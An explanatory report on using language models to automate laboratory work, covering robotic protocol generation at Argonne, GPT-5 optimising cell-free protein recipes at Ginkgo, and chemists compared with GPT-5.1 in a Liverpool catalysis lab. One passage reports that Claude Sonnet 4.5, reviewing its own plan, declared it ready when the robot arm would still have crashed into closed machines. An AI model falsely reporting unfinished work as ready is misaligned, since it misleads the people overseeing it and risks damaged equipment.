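# Can large language models automate laboratory and industrial work?

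## What it would take to automate physical and regulated work

A large language model is a program, trained on text and often on images and code, that produces text, plans or code on request. Companies and researchers increasingly run these models as agents, which repeatedly call software tools and use the results to choose the next step. This suits office work and programming, where every input and output is already a file. Laboratory research, clinical trials, drug manufacturing, factory production and construction also involve a lot of reading, planning and coding. But they also need people or machines to move materials, cells and patients take time to respond, and a regulator may demand to know who is responsible. How far language models can automate this work depends on how much of it happens outside the computer and how well the models connect to the machines and people there.

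Language models have come far in work done wholly on computers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's users certified it a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Performance on long software tasks is usually measured by "time horizon", which the evaluation group METR defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which a model should succeed half the time. By November the best models had reached about one working week, and the figure was doubling roughly every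 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models do less well on less clearly defined work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A likely reason, given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. This difficulty extends to much physical work, where success is slow to confirm.

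### From a line of text to a moved liquid

A language model outputs text, so it acts on the physical world indirectly. It writes a structured order or code, software validates it, a machine or a person carries it out, and the model reads the result as text or numbers.

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) built such a chain at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They tested it with quantitative PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling while a dye glows more brightly as the copies accumulate. A pipetting instruction starts as a line of English in a set form: transfer this volume of this reagent from one well of a plastic plate to another, mix three times, eject the tip. Agents produce these lines by searching the web for a procedure, drafting the steps and criticising the draft.

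A model then translates the whole procedure into YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. Each entry names a device, an action and the values it needs. The correct file for this experiment has eighteen entries. The first starts the program that does all the pipetting on an Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot common in university laboratories. The other seventeen are commands to open, close and run the machines that seal, heat, unseal and read the plate, and to move the plate between those machines.

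The laboratory's control software checks that every named device exists, can perform the action and has the right values, then runs the file in a simulated copy of the laboratory. A collision or a missing plate stops the simulation and sends an error message in English back to the model, which tries again. Once the file passes, a researcher checks that it makes scientific sense before the OT-2 draws up any liquid. The plate reader then returns a fluorescence value for each well. In the Argonne run, the test wells were bright, the control wells stayed at baseline, and the values agreed with those a scientist had obtained by hand.

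Hsu and colleagues tried six models from 2025, and the checks caught errors in the files from five of them. Those five left out the commands that open the heating machine and the plate reader, so the robot arm would have driven a plate into a closed lid. GPT-5 got the file right the first time. Error messages from the simulation brought the other five to a physically workable file within three attempts. One of those files, from the weakest model, still had no command to peel the seal off the plate before reading it. The simulation did not catch this because it doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology, and a researcher had to point it out. Self-review was a poor substitute for the simulation. With the simulation off and a harder two-plate plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its work twice and then declared it ready, even though the robot arm would still have moved plates into closed machines.

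Newer systems write better code. Five months after *PRISM* (January 2026), *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (June 2026) reported that 88.2% of its agent's protocols passed the checks for Opentrons robots, compared with 32.4% for Opentrons' own AI tool. In the lab, the agent's protocols produced 15 of the 16 intended mutants of two genes.

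A robot can run valid code and still dispense the wrong volume of liquid. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AEGIS* that the OT-2, a pipetting robot, has no sensor for how much liquid its tip has taken up. If the tip is missing, or half the volume stays inside it, the robot still logs the step as completed, and the bad measurement goes to the software that chooses the next experiment. Pipetting machines with pressure sensors cost $100,000 to $300,000. Setty and colleagues instead monitored the OT-2 with a webcam. Their system detected a missing tip in five out of five trials and a partial dispense of coloured dye in three out of five. It detected no partial dispenses of water, which is hard to see on camera.

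They also built a checker for mistakes in which the robot follows its code correctly but the procedure is biologically unsound. A typical mistake is using the same pipette tip in a DNA sample and then in the control well that must contain no DNA. The checker gives a language model 22 written rules and the robot's code. On 24 test protocols it scored 0.97, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, though the score covers only breaches of those rules. People make this mistake too, since two of the eleven protocols that the team had taken from Opentrons' published material as correct examples reused tips wrongly.

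Connecting the devices is laborious because most have their own programming interface. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver that controls each device through simple "read" and "write" commands, such as getting or setting a temperature, and tells the agent which safety limits the driver will enforce. Anthropic estimates that the standard cuts integration work from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The standard does not yet support equipment without a programming interface.

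A person can also carry out the physical step, often a technician reading the protocol from a screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a more unusual arrangement, a marketplace called RentAHuman where an agent can post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence of completion and release the payment.

### Five functions

The Argonne experiment involved several kinds of work. Physical and regulated jobs generally contain five functions: choosing what to do, turning it into machine instructions, handling materials, checking the result, and taking legal responsibility for it. Zhu and Cai use nearly the same division. They ask that every report on a physical AI system state separately who sets the goal, who converts it into actions, what the machinery can do, how success is measured, and who bears responsibility.

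Choosing what to do means deciding which experiment, product or design is worth the effort, and under what conditions. At Argonne, people chose the reaction. Turning that choice into machine instructions meant translating English into YAML, and the models did most of this. Handling materials includes pipetting and transferring plates, as well as stocking tips and reagents, clearing jams and cleaning up.

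Checking the result means confirming both that the step happened as ordered and that the measurement means what it appears to mean. A plate reader will return a number even for a well that received only half its reagent. Answering for the work legally means that a person or company holds the licence, signs the record and bears the consequences if something goes wrong. This hardly matters for a demonstration with harmless DNA, but it matters a great deal for a medicine, which a manufacturer must make, record and release under rules known as good manufacturing practice. A regulator cannot license, fine or prosecute a model, so people remain responsible even where a model has made every technical decision.

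Automating one function does not automate the others, because each has its own bottleneck. Better code does not give a laboratory another robot arm, reliable plate handling does not show that the plate holds the right sample, and a perfect measurement does not transfer liability to anyone. Knowledge of a field also does not ensure skill in running its equipment. Zhu and Cai cite a 2025 study of agents operating an atomic-force microscope, in which agents that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably operate the instrument well.

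Progress in one function can add work to the others. If an agent proposes a hundred experiments a day, people or machines have to handle and check them all. Small error rates also compound across steps. If each of eighteen steps worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, the full sequence would finish without a failure only about 83% of the time.

### Fixed and adaptive automation

"Robot" covers two different kinds of machine. One kind, fixed automation, repeats programmed movements between programmed positions. The OT-2 works this way, as did the arm at Argonne. Such machines are fast and consistent as long as everything is in its programmed position, but the gripper will miss a plate that sits two centimetres to the left.

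An adaptive robot adjusts its movements to what its cameras or other sensors detect. Many recent ones use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Zhu and Cai warn against overestimating these robots, since a robot can execute a short movement well while something else sets the goal and decides when to stop.

The distinction matters for judging claims about automated laboratories and factories, because adding a language model to fixed automation changes which program runs but not the range of possible movements. Many impressive demonstrations are of this type. An agent can also explore adaptively and then write a fixed program based on what it finds. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude nudged a laser, checked through a camera where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command.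 But the agent has to interpret the physical situation correctly. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to steer Claude away from treating the resulting errors as software bugs.

### Self-driving laboratories before language models

Self-driving laboratories predate large language models. They join automated equipment to software that uses each round of results to choose the next experiments, forming a closed loop. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. King's own group later built Adam, a machine for studying yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments that would distinguish them, ran those experiments with robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The published experiments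 date from 2004 and 2009. King calls Adam the first machine to make new scientific discoveries in this way, which is a large claim from its builder. A successor, Eve, applied closed-loop selection to early drug discovery in 2015.

Many later laboratories choose their experiments by Bayesian optimisation. This statistical method fits a model to the results so far, then picks the next conditions by balancing promising ones against ones about which little is known. It needs a list of quantities to vary and a score to improve, and it works well within those limits. It cannot read a paper, consult an instrument's manual or take a goal in plain English.

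Language models make laboratory automation more flexible and spare people from writing custom software. Coscientist, a 2023 system built on GPT-4, searched documentation, wrote and ran code, and controlled laboratory equipment to optimise a palladium-catalysed reaction, among other tasks. Cloud laboratories, which take remote orders through a software interface, have made it easier still to connect models to equipment, and GPT-5 has run protein experiments in one operated by the company Ginkgo. Laboratories still need reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and domain-specific error handling, which Zhu and Cai observe supply much of the actual autonomy. King adds that a false command is worse than a false sentence because it can wreck equipment or waste scarce material.

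King grades scientific autonomy from 0, where software performs only the calculations people request, to 5, where a system finds important problems and pursues them without human direction. A closed-loop system is at level 3. It selects, runs and analyses experiments, while people specify the objective, the available actions and the limits. To reach level 4, it would have to form its own subsidiary questions across a broad field. King judges that no current system matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

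### Amdahl's law

Suppose that models do take over part of a job and do it very quickly. How much sooner does the whole job finish? The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the answer in 1967 for computers with many processors, and the arithmetic applies to any sequence of steps. Let the original job take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time which the new technology accelerates. If that share runs s times faster, it now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

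S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

When p = 0.5, half the time in a process goes on work a model can accelerate. If the model does that half ten times faster, the whole process runs about 1.8 times faster. If the model does it instantly, s is infinite, p/s is zero, and S is 1/0.5, or 2. The speed-up cannot exceed two unless something also shortens the other half.

The share p is a share of elapsed time, which can differ greatly from the share of effort, skill or wages. Designing an experiment may take most of the thought but very little of the time. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work in a fixed order, which may not always hold. A model that picks better experiments may need fewer rounds to reach an answer, which saves both physical and planning time, and a laboratory with more robots can run many experiments in parallel. But neither change shortens a single incubation or the months for which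 a trial must follow each patient.

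## GPT-5 running protein experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes six months of experiments in a Boston cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein, robots mixed them, and the measurements went back to the model for its next designs. The best recipe cost 40% less per gram of protein than the best published one. It is hard to tell how much of that saving came from the model, because people also changed the materials during the study. All the authors work or have worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for the study.

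### Making protein without cells

Living cells make a protein by copying its gene from DNA into RNA, then stringing amino acids together in the order the RNA specifies. Biotechnologists usually insert the gene into cells and wait for them to grow. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break the cells open, keep the liquid containing the protein-making machinery, called lysate, and add DNA for the protein they want. The mixture also needs amino acids, salts, a source of energy, building blocks for RNA, and a buffer to keep the acidity steady. These ingredients interact, so the best amount of one depends on the others. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that ingredients become the limiting expense when robots run thousands of reactions instead of the dozens that people run.

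The test protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), an engineered jellyfish protein. It glows green, so a plate reader can measure its quantity from the brightness. A recipe's titre is the weight of protein that a litre of mixture yields, and its specific cost is the price of the ingredients in that litre divided by the titre. GPT-5 had to minimise the specific cost, which excludes the cost of the robots, staff and computing.

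The recipe to beat came from Michael Jewett's research group. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026; preprint August 2025) reported a yield of 2.4 grams of protein per litre from a mixture that cost $1,676 a litre, or $698 per gram of protein. The group had aimed to cut the cost of the reagents, meaning everything except lysate and DNA, and had brought it down to $143 a litre. Lysate and DNA made up the other $1,533, so any large further saving had to come from using less of those two or getting more protein out of them.

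### One round of the loop

GPT-5 designed its experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four wells per recipe. The other 72 wells held control reactions and known amounts of purified sfGFP, which the software used to calibrate the readings.

The model wrote each plate as a JSON file, another plain-text format for structured data. A program checked the file using Pydantic, a Python library that compares data with a schema (a formal description of what valid data must contain). The schema had three layers. The first covered the whole plate, including its layout, reserved columns and number of controls. The second checked that each reaction appeared in enough wells. The third compared the reagents in each reaction with the laboratory's stock and the permitted volumes. A recipe that called for a chemical Ginkgo did not have would fail this check before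 any robot moved. Because some designs did not pass, Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 generate about twice as many as they needed.

The team also tried ranking the designs that passed. For the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, criticised and scored each design. Its scores did not clearly predict which recipes would work, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, which the team ran without the scoring.

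Ginkgo's software then converted each file into a run for Catalyst, the program that controls the laboratory. Unlike the models at Argonne, GPT-5 wrote none of the machine instructions. Ginkgo staff wrote every Catalyst protocol, and the model chose only what went into each well. Smith and colleagues set it up this way so that GPT-5 would work on biology instead of debugging robots.

The laboratory consists of wheeled carts, each with one instrument and a robot arm that passes plates to and from a connecting track. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes the machines as standing in glass cases, with a big screen listing each robot's tasks for the day. For each plate, a dispenser put 2 microlitres of base buffer into every well. A second machine, which moves droplets with sound, added up to 11 microlitres of the ingredients GPT-5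 had chosen. Other machines added 2 microlitres of DNA and 5 of lysate, bringing the total to 20. The plate then usually sat at 30°C for 20 hours before a plate reader measured the glow. Software converted the brightness into titres and sent them back to GPT-5 as a file.

GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a batch of data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Eliminating that hour would shorten a 21-hour cycle by less than 5%. When the laboratory was busy, incubation alone could take 30 hours.

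### Six rounds in six months

Smith and colleagues number the rounds from Step 0 to Step 5.

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked with no earlier data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Web access, a computer, the rival preprint, fuller data, new DNA and better lysate |
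| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' rubric for grading GPT-5's reasoning |

These plates add up to 480 and the recipes to 28,008, although the paper gives the recipe total as 29,527. OpenAI's larger figures, 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, cover everything the project ran.

Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that both teams were somewhat surprised when GPT-5's first reaction designs made any protein at all. In its plain-English laboratory notebook, GPT-5 noted that early results from supposedly identical wells varied too much, with a spread of more than 40% of their average. Ginkgo staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the sound-driven dispenser would measure them accurately, and reformulated others that were forming solids. The typical spread then fell to 17%.

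In Step 1, the recipes became cheaper but did not yield more protein. GPT-5 also requested new reagents in its notebook, so many that the team had the model rank them. Staff bought those that were commercially available, which excluded most of the enzymes it had requested. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly in Step 2, when costs fell again and titres rose.

The biggest improvement came in Step 3, after the team changed several things at once. Ginkgo switched to a new version of the plasmid, the ring of DNA that carries the gene, and improved the way it made lysate. GPT-5 received internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and the preprint by Olsen and colleagues. It also began receiving raw readings, dispensing errors and true incubation times. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty says the team "took the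 gloves off." Steps 3 to 5 took two months and produced the record.

The best result, $422 per gram, comes from a retest in 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand. In those tubes the recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than the 2.39 that Olsen and colleagues had reported. In the robots' 384-well plates it produced only 0.29 grams per litre, or roughly $4,400 per gram. The reaction needs oxygen, and less of it reaches the liquid in a small, deep well. The benchmark recipe also yields less in plates, an estimated 0.25 grams per litre. Another GPT-5 recipe cost $430 per gram in tubes and averaged 0.72 grams per litre in plates, although its yield varied widely between wells.

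Oxygen affects protein yield so much that changing the vessel can matter as much as changing the recipe. Olsen and colleagues got 3.7 grams of protein per litre from their own mixture in a small bioreactor fed with pure oxygen. At $1,676 per litre of mixture, the protein would cost about $450 per gram, excluding the oxygen.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, GPT-5 tried to reduce the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents, and the wells ended up too full. Jiao, apparently describing the same plate, says the model specified a negative amount of water and technicians ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume. On the other plate, GPT-5 divided by the wrong power of ten when converting units, which left only glucose and ribose from its chosen ingredients, and no protein formed. A Ginkgo employee, writing in *AI Agent-Driven Biochemical Optimization*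 (2026), likened the model to a new graduate student, eager and "unburdened by actual experience." The error rate is low in large part because it counts only designs that had already passed the schema's validation.

The recipes did not work for every protein. Smith and colleagues tried one of their six best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six of the twelve proteins were plentiful enough to see on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Olsen and colleagues had tested their recipe on fifteen medical proteins, and it produced all of them, with adjustments for those that need a different chemical environment.

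### What people did

People chose the problem, the protein and the measure of success. Shetty told Buntz that the two companies brainstormed several problems before settling on this one, and that humans are still good at picking the questions. Smith and colleagues describe the human part of the laboratory work as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. Their list of contributions suggests this was a lot of work. Eight people made batches of lysate, five prepared reagent stocks, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Another eight prepared, loaded and unloaded materials and did the manual experiments.

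GPT-5 took over much of the first of the five functions, choosing what to do, but people had set the problem and the list of ingredients it could choose from. Ginkgo's programmers translated its choices into machine instructions. Robots did most of the liquid handling once people had stocked them. The model and people shared the checking, with the model spotting the noisy wells and people finding out why they were noisy. As at Argonne, legal responsibility hardly came up.

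### Where the 40% came from

GPT-5's best recipe lowered the cost per gram of protein because the mixture was cheaper and yielded more protein per litre. At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, the mixture cost about $1,283 a litre, 23% less than the benchmark's $1,676. With the benchmark's yield, that saving would have lowered the cost to about $535 per gram. The higher yield accounts for the remaining drop to $422.

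The cost per litre fell mostly because the new recipes used less lysate and DNA. The benchmark used 30% lysate and 8.7 nanomolar DNA, while all six of the best new recipes used 25% and 5 nanomolar. These lower amounts do not appear to be GPT-5's discoveries, because Smith and colleagues give them as the standard amounts for all reactions, and the robots dispensed the same volume of each into every test well. A heading in one of GPT-5's notebook entries also describes plates with 5,000 nanolitres of lysate, which is 25% of a well, as closest to "the requested format."

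Smith and colleagues put the cost of reagents at $26 per gram, or about $79 a litre, down from $143 a litre. Reagents therefore account for $64 of the $393 saved on each litre, and lysate and DNA account for the other $329. The following table converts these amounts into savings per gram. Each saving is shown as a range because a dollar saved per litre saves more per gram when the titre is low, so the split depends on which change is counted first.

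| Change | Saving per gram | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Less lysate and DNA | $108–137 | 39–50% |
| Cheaper reagents | $21–27 | 8–10% |
| More protein per litre | $113–147 | 41–53% |

The reagent saving is the part most clearly due to GPT-5. Its best recipe used about 80% less of three nucleoside monophosphates, which are building blocks of RNA and among the costlier reagents, than the benchmark recipe did. It replaced a fourth with guanine, a cheaper precursor. But Olsen and colleagues had already reported that guanine and ribose could replace that ingredient, and GPT-5 had read their preprint.

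The higher titre has at least three possible causes: GPT-5's recipes, the improved lysate and the new plasmid. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also noted that the simultaneous changes make the gains hard to attribute. The model's choices explain between 50% and 61% of the saving if the recipes caused all of the increase in titre, and about 10% if they caused none of it. An estimate of about half therefore seems generous, and the published results don't show where in that range the true share lies.

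Some of the saving in the table's first row may also be due to GPT-5's recipes. Olsen and colleagues found that the yield of their recipe was quite sensitive to the amount of lysate, so cutting the lysate to 25% with no other change might have reduced their titre. GPT-5's recipes would then have had to make up the loss.

Ginkgo could have settled much of this by mixing the benchmark recipe with its own lysate (at 25%) and plasmid (at 5 nanomolar) and measuring it alongside GPT-5's. The comparison instead relies on the numbers that Olsen and colleagues published. Their recipe gave yields within about 9% of one another at three sites, so a change of laboratory alone probably doesn't explain a 27% gain. But Ginkgo grew its cells in controlled fermenters instead of shaken flasks, and had deliberately improved the lysate before Step 3. The cost figures also use the lysate price from Olsen and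 colleagues, so they leave out any extra cost of making Ginkgo's version.

Shetty's best evidence for GPT-5's own insight is a suggestion the model made before it saw the preprint. It noted that nucleoside triphosphates, the usual building blocks for RNA, were a major expense, and suggested using the cheaper monophosphates instead. The same substitution is central to the benchmark recipe. But the idea was not new. Three of the nine older recipes that Olsen and colleagues compared already used monophosphates, so GPT-5 could have learned it from its training data. Finding a useful idea in a large literature still has some value to a laboratory.

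GPT-5's explanations of why its recipes worked are less well supported. For example, reactions in Step 5 with spermidine, a cheap additive, had almost twice the median titre of those without it. But the model had not assigned spermidine at random, so it may have added it to mixtures that were better in other ways. Only three of the six best recipes contain spermidine. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

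### No other designer had the same robots

The study did not compare GPT-5 with a human team or a classical optimiser using the same robots, materials and number of plates. An obvious comparison would be design of experiments, a family of statistical methods that vary many ingredients at once in a planned pattern and fit a model to the results. With 480 plates, this or Bayesian optimisation might have found an equally good or better recipe.

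The researchers who set the benchmark worked with far less data. Meagan Olsen, then a PhD student, tested 1,231 recipes in more than 40 experiments over four months, according to Nature's *Will self driving robot labs replace biologists*. The work took about 175 hours at the bench. She and her colleagues combined design of experiments, a machine-learning tool and their own knowledge of the chemistry, and found no single computational tool superior. GPT-5 had about 24 times as many recipes to learn from, and it already had their result when it started its best rounds.

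The study shows that GPT-5 could design hundreds of valid plates, use the results and keep improving, which was not a given in 2025. Smith and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they say they believe nobody could have run so many experiments so quickly without a language model driving an automated laboratory. They also expect this kind of optimisation to become common across biology and chemistry. But the robots supplied the throughput, and a conventional algorithm can also design plates. The language model's distinctive contributions were reading papers, asking for ingredients not on its list and noticing faults in the data. The study does not measure how much any of these helped.

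Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". Buntz reports that he was more guarded with Nature, describing the new recipe as "broadly similar" to his own and saying it was hard to know how much his group's work had helped GPT-5. In Nature's *Automated robot scientists spark debate over the future of lab work*, the protein engineer Philip Romero called such systems "the future of biology", while other researchers doubted their use for work that needs dexterity or has no clear measure of progress. Cell-free synthesis avoids both problems because its steps are all pipetting and the protein's glow shows progress clearly. Andrew Beam, of the AI start-up Lila Sciences, raised a different limit in Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. He thinks most Nobel-level discoveries require a new idea, which running more experiments will not supply.

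Ginkgo has since started selling the AI-optimised mixture, and on March 2, 2026, it opened its cloud laboratory to outside customers, with runs from $39. The product page for Ginkgo's *CFPS Economy kit* advertises over 40% more protein per dollar than the company's standard kit. Chowdhry reported in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site* that the drug company Novo has also bought a Ginkgo laboratory for its research site in Massachusetts.

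Jewett had objected that OpenAI's robots could run some 30,000 experiments while his students did 1,231 by hand, and asked who would find the better recipe if both sides had robots. Ginkgo planned to test this in a contest between Jewett and a team of OpenAI agents starting September 14, according to 张's report on a Chinese financial news site, *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制*. Days before the start, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. Scientists were uneasy, and Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, said that everyone was afraid of losing. Ginkgo replaced the duel with an open event in which any scientist could join a human team or enter their own.

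The new contest was due to run from mid-October to the end of 2026. Entrants submit recipes for making three proteins, beginning with sfGFP, and Ginkgo's robots mix each recipe and measure the result. Each team may add up to ten chemicals to a common list, and neither side sees the other's choices. The later proteins are harder, and their scores also depend on whether the protein folds correctly. People and agents use the same robots in the contest, which they did not in the original study. In a separate chemistry experiment, chemists and a language model have already used the same robotic laboratory.

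## Chemists and a language model compared in the same robotic laboratory

In spring 2026, chemists at the University of Liverpool made the kind of comparison that the Ginkgo project lacked. Four chemists and the language model GPT-5.1 started from the same data and used the same robot and ingredients. Each side had 160 experiments in which to find a mixture that produces hydrogen quickly under light, and the model made two separate attempts. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues report in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* that the chemists' best recipe clearly beat the best recipe from one of the model's attempts. It also beat the best recipe from the other attempt, but by a margin that could be due to chance.

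### The task and the robot

A photocatalyst absorbs light and uses the energy to drive a chemical reaction. In the Liverpool reaction, light frees electrons in a semiconductor, and platinum helps those electrons turn hydrogen ions in the water into hydrogen gas. Another ingredient, such as ascorbic acid (vitamin C), is used up replacing the lost electrons.

The list of 25 ingredients included 16 possible light absorbers. Four were "nanoCOFs", tiny particles of porous organic crystal suspended in water, and 12 were mineral powders such as titanium dioxide. The rest were a platinum salt, three electron donors, three surfactants or stabilisers, an acid and a base. Each mixture could contain up to ten ingredients in a 5-millilitre vial, with liquids measured in 0.25-millilitre steps.

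A robot arm on a wheeled base carried the vials between stations. One station weighed out powders, and another pumped in liquids while a scale tracked the weight. A third filled the vials with nitrogen and crimped on the caps. The vials sat above a lamp that imitates sunlight, and then a gas chromatograph measured the hydrogen. In 2020, an earlier version of this robot ran almost 700 catalysis experiments in eight days, according to the University of Liverpool.

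GPT-5.1 proposed 16 mixtures at a time through Opsight, the group's optimisation software. A small program turned each batch into a text file in the format the robot's software already used, then sent back the hydrogen measurements and the amounts actually dispensed. As at Ginkgo, the model chose what went into each vial and wrote no machine instructions. The returned amounts showed dispensing errors, which the OT-2 pipetting robot cannot detect. The liquid doses were almost always accurate, but 28% of the powder doses were off by at least one 0.2-milligram step.

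### A shared start, then separate branches

GPT-5.1 designed the first 20 batches, or 320 experiments, with an hour of light for each vial. The researchers had given it ten files of background material, and it could search the web. The model found that SDS, a common detergent, worked well with nanoCOF2, the platinum salt and ascorbic acid. The researchers then cut the light to 15 minutes because the detector had been overloading, and the model used three more batches to re-measure its better mixtures.

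The campaign split after batch 23. The chemists designed the next ten batches in one branch, and GPT-5.1 designed them in another. When the model lost track of its results near the end, the team repeated its last four batches with a new prompt, and the repeat led to the same best recipe. A second model run also started from batch 23. The whole study took 912 experiments.

The chemists therefore started with the results of 368 experiments that the model had designed, including the finding that SDS helped. The study compares people continuing the model's work with the model continuing its own, so it does not show how either would have done from the beginning.

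### What the 15 repeats support

Yeow and colleagues made each branch's best recipe another 15 times. The chemists' recipe averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen per hour, with a standard deviation of 8. The recipe from the model's first run averaged 117 ± 17, and the one from its second run 103 ± 15.

A t-test compares the gap between two averages with its uncertainty. For the chemists and the first model run, the standard error of the gap is √(8²/15 + 17²/15), or about 4.9. Dividing the gap of 9 by this error gives a t of about 1.9, just short of the conventional significance threshold of roughly 2.1 for samples like these.

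| Comparison | Gap (µmol/h) | 95% interval | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists minus first model run | 9 | −1 to 19 | 1.9 |
| Chemists minus second model run | 23 | 14 to 32 | 5.2 |
| First model run minus second | 14 | 2 to 26 | 2.4 |

These figures describe three recipes, so they give little evidence of how the chemists or the model would do on average. Repeating a recipe shows how consistently the robot can make it, but not how much the outcome would vary if the whole search began again. The last row gives some idea of that variation, because two runs of the same model from the same starting data ended with recipes 14 micromoles apart, which is more than the gap between the chemists and the model's better run. One human campaign and two model campaigns are too few to estimate how often the chemists would win.

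The records suggest that the chemists won this time because they looked beyond nanoCOF2. Their first idea was to try SDS with the other three nanoCOFs, and their best recipe used nanoCOF4. When the researchers restarted the model 20 times at batch 24, 194 of its 320 proposals combined nanoCOF2 with platinum, ascorbic acid and SDS, and only two used nanoCOF4 in place of nanoCOF2. The first model run did eventually find a good blend of nanoCOF2 and nanoCOF4.

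The chemists also tried more distinct mixtures, 88 compared with 75 and 64 in the two model runs, even though they made most of their early mixtures three times each. They then raised the amount of platinum step by step and used 22 of their last 32 experiments to retest their top three recipes. That may be why the results for their winning recipe had about half the spread of those for the model's two winners.

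### The chemists' 35 hours

The chemists logged 34.65 person-hours reviewing data, discussing hypotheses and choosing experiments, or about 13 minutes per experiment. GPT-5 took about an hour per round in the Ginkgo project. At that pace, a model would take about ten hours for ten batches, and it could run overnight.

Elapsed time may matter more than hours of work. The chemists' log runs from March 23 to April 10, with no entries for the six days around Easter. At its 2020 pace, the robot could have run 160 experiments in under two days. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, a study from the same group, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that human decisions can become the slowest step when robots work around the clock. In terms of Amdahl's law, a model that is always available can then speed up a large share of the process.

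But the model needed people to assemble its background files, notice the overloaded detector, write new instructions and restart the software when it failed. The 34.65 hours don't include that time. The model proposed SDS in 14 of 20 trial starts with the background files, but in only four of 20 without them. The files included the main earlier paper on nanoCOFs, which the model found for itself in only five of the 20 starts without the files. In ten of those 20, it found a different paper, which reported that SDS was strongly harmful in a similar system.

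### Errors the model could and could not have caught

A gas chromatograph records a peak for each gas, and the area under the peak gives the amount. In the first 20 batches, the best mixtures made so much hydrogen that the tops of their peaks split, a sign that the detector was overloaded. GPT-5.1 received only the areas, which did not show that readings above about 60 micromoles per hour might be too low. The chemists saw the split peaks and shortened the light exposure. Re-measuring the better mixtures then took 48 experiments.

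The researchers also observed that SDS made particles of nanoCOF2 clump together, but they did not tell the model this during the comparison. Without SDS, the particles were mostly about 40 nanometres across, but with it they formed clumps of about 8 micrometres, nearly 200 times wider. The researchers followed this up in a side experiment with two related detergents that were not on the list of ingredients. The best recipe from the first 20 batches averaged 93 micromoles per hour with SDS and 108 with one of these detergents, ammonium lauryl sulfate. The gain from this substitution was about as large as the gain from the 160 experiments of the model's second run.

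A more capable model would have missed the same two things, because it would not have been given the information either. Sending the model the full chromatograph traces and a photograph of each vial might have helped, since current models can read images.

GPT-5.1 also made errors of its own. The platinum came as chloroplatinic acid, which is only about 40% platinum by weight, but the model treated all of it as platinum. One of its first mixtures contained 0.0036 milligrams of the compound and 0.017 milligrams of nanoCOF1. By the model's method, the platinum came to 21% of the weight of the nanoCOF, above the 15% that earlier research recommended. The true figure was about 8%, which the model could have worked out from the chemical formula it had. It often made the same mistake in the trial starts. Both sides later discovered that more platinum helped, and the error may have delayed that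 discovery.

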